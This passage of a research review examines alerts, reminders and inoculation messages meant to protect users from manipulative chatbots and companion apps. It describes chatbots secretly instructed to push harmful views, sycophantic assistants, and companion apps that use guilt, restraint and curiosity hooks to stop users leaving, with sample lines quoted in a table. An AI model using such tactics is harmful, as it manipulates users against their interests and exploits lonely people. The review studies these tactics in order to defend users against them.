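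Participants also started chatting right after reading the briefings, an advantage the briefings would lack in everyday use. Lessons about manipulation can fade within days, so alerts might do better by comparison a week later, but the experiment didn't test this.

### DISARM and its 17 tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed alerts on a chatbot with a hidden aim. Their interface, DISARM, uses a list of 17 tactics from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). The tactics are fear, guilt, shame, flattery, moral outrage, hope, pity, gaslighting, defaults, framing a choice as a gain or loss, scarcity, starting with a small request, peer pressure, authority, popularity, group loyalty and prestige. DISARM sorts them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

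One topic in the trial was whether paid services are a good way to meet people. Suppose the chatbot recommends a subscription and adds, "You're clearly someone who makes smart decisions", a line from Shen and colleagues' example of flattery. A small tag under the reply would label it as emotional pressure. If the user clicked on the reply, DISARM would highlight the compliment, name the tactic and explain that praise can make people less resistant to a suggestion. It would also name the flattery's possible aim, here to sell something.

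Users first see these features after the chatbot's third reply, when a compulsory notice warns them that the chatbot could be manipulative. After a short tutorial, they decide whether to read the explanations. An earlier version had a permanent panel listing every tactic so far, but the 12 people who tried that version rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming.

In the trial, 488 US adults chose a topic they were unsure about and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view, such as that overworking leads to better outcomes. Without DISARM, people's agreement with this view rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. With DISARM it rose by 3.3 points, or 78% less.

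The difference of about 12 points (d = 0.50) has a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3, so DISARM may have removed between about half and all of the shift. That difference is much larger than the 2 points from Orchinik and Rand's short warning, though the chatbots and topics were different. Some participants may have reported less change because the notice made it obvious that the researchers were interested in manipulation.

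The trial can't show which part of DISARM worked. The notice is itself a forewarning and might have had much of the effect without any tags. No group got a warning before the conversation, so the trial also can't compare advance warnings with help given mid-conversation.

The alerts were also unrealistically accurate, because the chatbot picked a tactic before writing each reply and DISARM displayed that choice. The researchers had tried using a language model as a detector, but it agreed with human labels little more often than chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even the two people who labelled the replies agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). A company that secretly uses its chatbot to manipulate people is unlikely to disclose the tactics, so a real version of DISARM would need a much better detector.

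### Do alerts help people notice manipulation?

DISARM comes closer than AI Watchdog to showing that alerts can help people notice manipulation they would otherwise miss in their own chats. DISARM users rated the chatbot's advice as more biased than the control group did (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and trusted its intentions less (3.51, compared with 5.02). But they had read in the notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, so they may have been repeating that. A better test would be whether people could spot the tactics in a new conversation with the alerts off.

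Neither study shows that alerts overcome people's failure to notice sycophancy. In AI Watchdog, participants across all five groups flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the suggestions in them, the highest rate for any pattern. DISARM's chatbot, like those in the political experiments, mostly argued for views that participants doubted (their initial agreement averaged about 36 out of 100). Neither study tested a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel.

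*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts in people's own conversations. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that checked replies for problems such as flattery and overconfidence. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour didn't clearly change. AI Watchdog improved decisions without measurably raising awareness, so researchers need to measure both.

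### False alarms and missed influence

People with dismissable alerts in AI Watchdog saw about 13 alerts over 28 replies. About four of the alerts flagged replies where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. Most of these four were probably false alarms, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies. The detector caught about 87% of the planned manipulation and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other replies.

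False alarms would make up a larger share of alerts in ordinary use than in the experiment, where more than a third of the replies were meant to be manipulative. If only 5 in 100 replies were, the same detector would flag about 4 of those 5 and 21 of the other 95, so about one alert in six would be correct.

Real manipulation may also be harder to detect, because it may not match the detector's definitions so closely. The researchers told the chatbot to write compliments like "that's a really smart way to approach it", and the detector's definition of flattery included "That's the smartest approach!"

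A detector can also identify a tactic correctly and still miss what changes the user's mind. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from earlier research to 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only one measure, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to belief change, and only weakly (ρ = 0.137). An alert might therefore flag a clumsy compliment but miss a more persuasive argument.

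Alerts could also make people reject good advice. Participants in AI Watchdog made some choices after neutral replies, but the published results cover only their choices after manipulative ones. DISARM's trial had no honest chatbot for comparison. Neither study can therefore show whether alerts help people tell manipulative advice from honest advice or just make them more suspicious. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, DISARM users became less convinced that AI assistants in general have people's interests at heart. Their ratings fell by 0.43 points out of 7 from the start of the study, compared with 0.06 in the control group.

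### Interruption and habituation

More demanding alerts don't seem to work better. People who had to answer each AI Watchdog alert followed 63.0% of the manipulative suggestions, while people who could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a response may use up attention people need to examine the chatbot's reply, but they didn't measure attention.

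Even a dismissable alert may stop working because of habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, measured habituation to computer security warnings by scanning the brains of 25 people and tracking the mouse movements of 80. People habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

A longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), showed 15 people warnings and other software images on five consecutive days. On average, their eyes settled on part of an image 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. In a second experiment, phone users saw about five warnings a day about app permissions. After three weeks they heeded the warnings much less, unless the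 warnings' appearance kept changing.

AI Watchdog's users saw more than twice that many alerts in a single session. If the alerts are mostly false or trivial, people may also start to ignore the important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that habituation to unimportant notifications may carry over to security warnings. Similarly, alerting people to every compliment could make them less likely to notice an alert about dangerous medical advice.

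Habituation may not be the only reason people dismiss warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that some researchers blame misunderstandings about what a warning means. Explaining the tactic, as DISARM does, might prevent some of these misunderstandings, and repeated explanations could work as boosters. But the trials of AI Watchdog and DISARM each lasted one session, so it is unknown whether their effects would fade or grow over months of use.

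### Relying on a second AI

People can over-trust the monitor as well as the chatbot. AI Watchdog missed about one in eight of the planned manipulations, and a user might take the absence of an alert as a sign that a reply was safe. Elangovan and colleagues' extension even shows users a message when it has found no issues. Smith and colleagues worry that alerts could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when it would be better to leave.

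A monitor also has to read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a downloadable model so that future versions could run on the user's device, but their prototype sent the chats to a model they hosted. They also point out that if a monitor can change people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, its owner could use it to steer them for the owner's benefit, so they want independent auditors to check the monitor too.

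## Emotional dependence on companion chatbots and reminders that they are not human

The manipulative chatbots in the AI Watchdog and DISARM trials pushed a hotel, a product or an opinion. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a friend, partner or mentor, and most make money from advertising or subscriptions. Their owners gain when people keep talking, so they care most about the moment a user tries to leave.

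### What companions do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots, though they don't need to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing app Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, perhaps partly because more messages give users more chances to say goodbye.

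The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each app and sorted the replies by hand. The companion tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. The average was 37.4% for the five apps that used these tactics, or 31% with Flourish included.

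To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit and how participants responded to it.

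| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
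| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Guilt | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

In 3.2% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

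All five lines kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The hint about "one more thing" worked best, making people stay six times as long and send about 16 times as many messages. These ratios are large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have been eager to leave. Nobody checked whether they would have come back to Jessie more often. The experiment shows that these lines can delay people, but not that they make people dependent.

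The extra messages were linked to anger with all five tactics, and also to curiosity when Jessie hinted at something more to say. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough," but another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

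Guilt had no measurable role, but it may matter only in relationships longer than 15 minutes. Curiosity doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

### Which tactics should a warning name?

The crudest tactics already put people off. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 after the restraint line and 70 after the guilt line, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the hint about one more thing.

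A warning about guilt and threats would therefore describe tactics users already dislike. Warning them about the hint would be more useful, because it keeps people longest without making them want to quit. But a warning may not be enough, because participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they seem to have noticed the trick without minding it much.

An inoculation message could supply the missing rebuttal. For example, it could warn users that a companion chatbot may hint at a secret when they try to leave, and explain that the chatbot will write the "secret" only if they ask for it, so they lose nothing by going. It could also tell users that they don't owe a chatbot a polite answer and can close the app. None of these experiments tested such a message.

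### Does using a companion lead to dependence?

Trials that followed people for weeks provide better evidence on dependence, because someone can stay in a chat another minute without needing the chatbot for comfort.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46) and after two weeks, but not after three. Replika may have made people more eager to see others, or it may have left them wanting company they weren't getting.

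Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued using Replika or playing the word games. Only 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group had continued, and six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had continued, and 26 were still playing.

This suggests that using a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day doesn't easily turn into a habit. But Wordle is a tough comparison because it offers a new puzzle every day. Participants also used Replika because the researchers asked them to, while the people at risk of dependence may be those who seek out a companion themselves. With fewer than 80 people finishing in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more.

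Guingrich and Graziano also describe a larger trial by Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. On average, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence.

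These links were small, and they don't show that longer use caused the dependence. People chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so those who were already lonely may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the changes over time could have had other causes.

In a five-week study, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise the study.

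How the chatbot behaves may matter too. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7; d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

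People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and participants' preference for asking friends and family for advice was 0.37 points weaker. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a companion that remembers its user might have a larger effect. However, slightly lower satisfaction over three weeks isn't dependence.

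Average results could also hide serious harm to a few people. If a companion chatbot raised dependence by two standard deviations in one user in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots are better at finding cases of emotional dependence but worse at showing what caused them. Signs of emotional over-reliance were common but scattered in the Character.AI and Replika conversations that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, appearing in only 9.8% of users' messages. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists nine articles that mention a risk of emotional dependence, though they did not necessarily measure it.

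Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks doesn't seem to make most people dependent on it. Much less is known about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day, or for years.

### What the reminder laws require

Without waiting for this evidence, lawmakers in twelve US states have required companion apps to disclose that users are talking to AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

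California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 243. New York's are in one sentence of its business law, *Section 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a notice | Users the company knows are minors, and anyone else if a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human | Every user |
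| When | For minors, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, as well as an initial disclosure. No set times for adults | At the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |
| What the notice must convey | That the companion is "artificially generated and not human". The three-hour notice must also remind minors to take a break | That the user "is not communicating with a human" |

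Neither law prescribes exact wording for the notice. California requires one for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an adult may never see it. Replika, for example, probably wouldn't meet this test, because it advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares". The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and that companies may want to show the notice anyway to avoid being sued.

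The three-hour rule affects only people who have very long conversations. Someone who chats for ten minutes a day, as in the Replika trial, would never trigger it. In New York, this person would still see a notice at the start of each day's chat, for a total of 21 in three weeks.

According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island, like New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon, like California, require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Washington's hourly notice for minors doesn't have to suggest a break, unlike the notices in California and Oregon.

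An early version of New York's rule, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a script in large type that ended with the words "It is unable to feel human emotion". Some later descriptions of the law still include this line, but the enacted section doesn't.

The missing line is important because someone can know that a companion isn't human and still believe that it cares about them, which is a form of over-trust. The notice that New York adopted doesn't challenge that belief. The longer one would have, but it might also have been more painful to read.

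### The case for reminders

An earlier, broader version of SB 243, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), would have reminded every user that the chatbot was not human at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. The committee's analysis makes the case for acting by describing companion chatbots as potentially addictive and especially risky for children, and by warning that they could replace human relationships. It also mentions OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which noted that some early testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it.

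The analysis also describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming increasingly isolated while talking to a Character.AI companion. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued that the law was falling behind the technology and that children needed protection. The committee presented the reminders as a way to counteract some of these problems.

Cases like this explain why lawmakers wanted to act quickly, but they don't show that a reminder would have helped. The argument for reminders depends on people forgetting that they are talking to software, and MultiState describes a concern that a chatbot's apparent empathy may cause this. If so, a notice could remind them with little downside. Young children may also be less sure than adults about what a chatbot is.

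California's reminder to take a break could help by interrupting a long session, which gives users a chance to stop even if they never forgot that the companion was a machine. A trial that tested only the full notice couldn't show which part had worked.

### The case against reminders

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, and Campos-Castillo explains it further in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026). Their article is an opinion paper, and some of its claims have much more support than others.

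The best-supported claim is that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot while knowing that it isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say several studies have found this. The claim also fits the Reddit user described earlier, who grieved over a change in a companion they knew was artificial.

They also claim that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in chatbots because they expect a machine not to judge or gossip about them, and decades of research suggest that sharing secrets makes people feel closer. There is some evidence for each step, but it doesn't follow that reading a reminder will make a user confide more. A trial would need to test that.

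They also warn that reminders could cause distress. Some users get comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder might make loneliness worse for someone who feels they have nobody else. This is plausible, but evidence that users feel this sadness doesn't show how much a reminder would add to it.

The most serious and most speculative claim is Campos-Castillo's suggestion that reminding a vulnerable person that they can't reach the companion in this reality might increase the risk of suicide. Campos-Castillo bases this on the final message of a young person who had written about joining a chatbot, and on two teenagers' interest in online communities about moving to other realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or both came from other problems. These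 cases do not show that a reminder contributed to a death.

The claims that reminders do nothing and that they do harm are in some tension. If people never forget that a companion is artificial, reminding them should have little effect. Reminders can hurt only if thinking about that fact changes how people feel, but then they might also help some people step back. Both claims could be true for different users, or for the same user at different times. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them.

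Ibrahim and colleagues tested a basic banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, and it had no detectable effect on people discussing a quarrel. This supports the view that such notices do little, but one conversation about a quarrel is a poor test of how they affect lonely people who use a companion chatbot every day.

A rare harm would also be hard to find in a trial. If reminders caused severe distress in one user in a thousand, a trial that showed them to 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such cases. Researchers would probably need to look for milder distress in small trials and check for serious harm in records from companies with many users.

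### Knowing that a chatbot is a machine

People often respond to things in ways that don't match their beliefs about them. Someone can cry at a film without thinking that an actor has died. Guingrich and Graziano cite research from the 1990s suggesting that people tend to treat computers as social beings. *Beyond humanism* describes the same effect with companion chatbots, whose users can know they are talking to a computer and still feel that it is "someone".

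In the farewell experiments, for example, the researchers told participants beforehand that they would talk to an AI companion, which was in effect a disclosure. Many still answered the pleas of the companion, Jessie, politely, and a few tried to comfort it. Some of this may have been playful or just a habit from texting friends, but the habit was enough to keep them typing, whatever they believed about Jessie.

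Even word games can prompt a mild version of this response. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, some people in the control group attributed mental states to their puzzles, perhaps because the game felt like an opponent. A reminder that the game was not human probably would not have taught them anything.

Beliefs about a chatbot may still matter. In the same trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives (ρ = 0.52, a fairly strong correlation). The researchers measured this view with 22 questions, including whether Replika had consciousness or could feel love. People who agree that a chatbot isn't human can still answer such questions very differently.

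A lesson that changed those answers might therefore do more than a reminder. But the correlation doesn't show that seeing Replika as humanlike caused the effects, since people who liked it more may have rated both higher. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported more positive effects, so making a companion seem less humanlike could remove a benefit as well as a risk.

A University of Oxford post on how people come to see a mind in language models raises a similar doubt about whether the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from this tendency. The post describes a proposed intervention inspired by methods for fighting misinformation, but cautions that even this may fail to override such a deep habit of mind.

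### Could inoculation reduce dependence?

The trials of warnings and lessons in earlier sections mostly measured trust, beliefs or choices soon after people saw the message, so they don't show whether inoculation or AI literacy training makes people less emotionally dependent weeks or months later.

In the studies closest to this question, Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy banner slightly reduced people's intention to use the chatbot again, while Zhou and colleagues' cards had no clear effect on interest in chatbots for companionship. Neither study tracked what people did afterward, and someone who finds it hard to stop may intend to use a companion less and fail.

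A better trial would recruit people who already use a companion often and randomly assign them to one of four messages:

- no message;
- New York's reminder that they aren't talking to a human;
- a reminder to take a break;
- an inoculation about farewell tactics, with some practice at ending a conversation.

The researchers would measure distress soon after each message, then dependence and time spent in the app several months later. They should also ask about loneliness and support, because a message that drove isolated people away from a companion without giving them anything else would not necessarily be a success.

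Practice might be especially useful, because many participants in the farewell experiments said they wanted to leave and then kept replying. They didn't need to be persuaded to go, but they may have needed to get used to closing a conversation without answering the companion's last message.

### Banning the tactics instead

Some newer laws put less of the burden on users. Washington will require companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). In September 2026, California enacted another law that will limit how long minors can use chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

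New York went further in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans 12 kinds of unsafe features in chatbots for minors, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers flattery, emotional appeals, and claims that a companion is alive or has human emotions. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness and guilt young users into staying longer.

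These rules should cover a companion that begs a 15-year-old not to leave. It is less clear whether they cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which makes no claim about feelings and doesn't obviously appeal to them. This tactic, which kept people in the conversation longest in the experiment, might therefore remain legal unless a court reads the law broadly or the state's attorney general adds a rule against it.

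The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and leaves the existing reminders in place. The ban applies to every user until the company verifies that they are an adult. Adults in New York who have passed an age check may still encounter all of these tactics, with only a notice that they aren't talking to a human.

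## Explanations of how models work compared with warnings about tactics

A notice that a chatbot isn't human leaves users to work out why that matters. A fuller message could explain how the chatbot produces its answers or how it might sway people. Many lessons do both, which makes it hard to tell which part helps.

### What each message is supposed to change

Explaining how a model works is supposed to lower unrealistic expectations. In their 2025 paper on over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users often don't know how a language model's answers can go wrong, and suggest that AI literacy lessons could correct this. They also want plain summaries of what a model can do, because a score of 85% on a standard benchmark means little to most users.

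Warning users about tactics, such as one-sided evidence, is supposed to help them recognise those tactics when a chatbot uses them. Warning them about a motive, for example that a campaign has set the chatbot up to win votes, is supposed to make them argue back even if they don't spot any particular tactic.

The evidence that messages work as intended is strongest for arguing back. Transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment show that people argued more after the longer partisan warning. The evidence for recognition is weaker, since AI Watchdog's briefings on manipulative patterns didn't clearly help people flag manipulative messages. Evidence on expectations is mostly self-reported. When Fan and colleagues asked people which tasks they would use AI for, 44.4% of those who had played LLMimic and answered the question mentioned finding information, compared with 50.5% in the video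 group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### The closest direct comparisons

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to either a mechanism explanation or a tactic warning. Zhou and colleagues came close in their health experiment, where some participants read about how language models work and also saw cards about risks. But the cards were mostly about errors rather than tactics, and the experiment measured trust and confidence, not decisions. Koyuturk and colleagues added training about sycophancy to a general literacy video and found no clear gain in accuracy, but they had only 60 participants.

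DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the most informative because it used a large sample to compare two messages about bias. The even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased reduced persuasion by 0.02 standard deviations, while the shorter partisan warning reduced it by 0.18. The difference was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.27.

The partisan warning partly explained how chatbots work. People read that chatbots learn from large amounts of text, much of it from media that favour the other party, and that this could tilt the chatbots' answers. They also read that developers design these systems to be neutral, and the warning didn't accuse anyone of trying to mislead them. People can therefore start to resist a chatbot if they learn that it is biased against their side, even without hearing about a motive.

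However, the partisan warning differed from the other message by giving both a cause and a direction for the bias, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the cause added anything. The chatbot was also arguing for what most economists believe, so the message with the larger effect on people's behaviour probably left them worse informed.

### Putting the results on one scale

Without a direct trial, the next best option is to compare results from separate experiments. This requires a common scale, because some researchers report odds ratios and others report differences between averages.

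Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58. To convert this to an effect size, imagine that everyone has some level of susceptibility and gives in if it passes a threshold. If these levels follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve, their standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, in units of log odds. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by this number gives:

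d = ln(0.58) × √3/π = −0.545 × 0.551 = −0.30

The same calculation converts the odds ratio's confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96 into an interval for d of −0.58 to −0.02. The table lists this with the other results, and a negative number means the chatbot or article had less influence. Most of the intervals, and the figure for the political warning, are calculated from the published statistics.

| Message | Influence measured | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
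|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic, a game about how models learn | Giving money or choosing a promoted hotel | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Short text on how ChatGPT works | Accepting wrong answers to puzzles | −0.25 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Partisan warning, shorter version | Giving up an economic misconception | −0.18 | −0.29 to −0.06 |
| Passages on why AI is unreliable | Believing a misleading article | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
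| General political warning, housing experiment | Moving towards the chatbot's position | −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Sycophancy and impact banners | Feeling in the right after a quarrel | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |

### Why the table isn't a ranking

The two lessons on how models work have the largest estimates but also the widest intervals. Even the gap between LLMimic, at the top of the table, and the sycophancy banners, at the bottom, could be due to chance, since it is about 0.21 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.51.

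Statistically significant results from small trials also tend to overestimate the true effect. The LLMimic trial had 274 people, so an estimated effect had to be about 0.28 or larger to be significant. If the game's true effect were 0.15, any significant estimate in the expected direction would be at least nearly twice as large as the true effect.

The same value of d can also represent effects of different sizes, depending on the spread it is measured against. The figure for the political warning uses the spread of attitudes among people who started from the same position, which is much narrower than the spread across all participants. If people's answers before and after the conversation correlated at 0.9, using the wider spread would shrink the effect from −0.15 to about −0.06 and move the political warning below the sycophancy banners in the table.

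The experiments also differed in length, control group and participants. LLMimic took 15 minutes and its control group watched a video, while the political warning took less than a minute and its control group saw no message. Estonian high-school students read the short text, while most participants in the other experiments were American adults.

Finally, reducing a chatbot's influence isn't always good. The LLMimic figure counts refusing to donate to a children's charity as a success. In the scenario where the chatbot tried to get money by any means, the effect was about −0.21, with an interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.3. That interval is too wide to show whether the game protected people from the kind of chatbot they most needed to resist.

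### Messages that mix the two approaches

The labels on these messages are also misleading, because LLMimic's lesson on training covers persuasion too. In the manipulative scenario, players who refused to pay were more likely than the video group to give reasons related to the AI. One complained that its replies were vague and unconvincing. These reasons might reflect what players had learned about training, about persuasion, or neither.

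Orchinik and Rand's political warning has the opposite mix. They call it an AI literacy intervention, but it is mainly about motives and one-sided evidence. It explains how models work mainly by pointing out that people can prompt a model to persuade, which tells users that the same model can behave differently depending on hidden instructions. A shorter warning without this point might work just as well, or people might find it less believable.

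Spearing and colleagues presented passages before a misleading article that both explained where AI gets its material and warned that it can invent experts. Differences between "literacy" and "warnings" across published studies therefore partly reflect how researchers labeled their messages.

### Does the target matter more than the message?

Some kinds of influence may be easier to resist than others, whatever message users are given. Someone who supports the death penalty can see that a chatbot is arguing against it. Flattery is harder to object to because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note in their banner study, it concerns how people see themselves rather than a claim about the world. A plausible error may contain nothing that a user would notice.

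The best available test compares similar messages against different targets. The political warning and the sycophancy banners both described a way a chatbot could sway people. The political warning removed roughly a quarter to a half of the chatbot's influence, while the banners offset about 13% to 14%, and possibly as much as a third. This fits the idea that flattery is harder to resist than political persuasion, although the ranges overlap. The political warning was also longer and, unlike the banners, mentioned a motive.

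Research on plausible errors suggests that making people more suspicious or motivated isn't enough. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, describes two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

In an experiment covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People answered 27% correctly without AI and 9% with it. Financial incentives raised accuracy with AI to 16%. McGuire's theory relies on a threat to motivate people, but the participants offered incentives had a reason to try harder and still did worse than people without AI.

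Obvious attempts to win people over may be easier to resist than plain arguments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 UK adults whether an imaginary city should approve a budget for flood risks. Participants read experts' advice to approve it, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. An assistant that used praise and emojis shifted people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100 less than a plain one did. So did an assistant that related its arguments to the user's job or hobbies.

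Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made people suspect the assistant was trying to persuade them. But an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one, which this explanation wouldn't predict. They also suggest personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone.

Whether prebunking explains how models work or warns about tactics probably matters, mainly because it determines what users can notice or check. If so, neither approach will be best in every case. Explaining why models invent sources shows users which answers to check, while a warning about one-sided evidence should be more useful when a campaign runs the chatbot. A warning about flattery might need a further step, such as asking for the other person's side of a quarrel.

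### Learning from AI's failures

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Aleksey Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, argues that instruction alone can't teach people when to trust a chatbot. They also need to experience its failures, with a teacher's guidance. Komissarov describes three stages. Learners are first impressed, then become disillusioned when a failure causes them problems, and finally learn which answers to accept, which to check and which to take to a human expert.

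Komissarov compares telling students about AI errors to the supporting arguments in McGuire's experiments, which gave little protection against an attack. But a student who has been fooled by an invented fact has felt the threat that inoculation requires.

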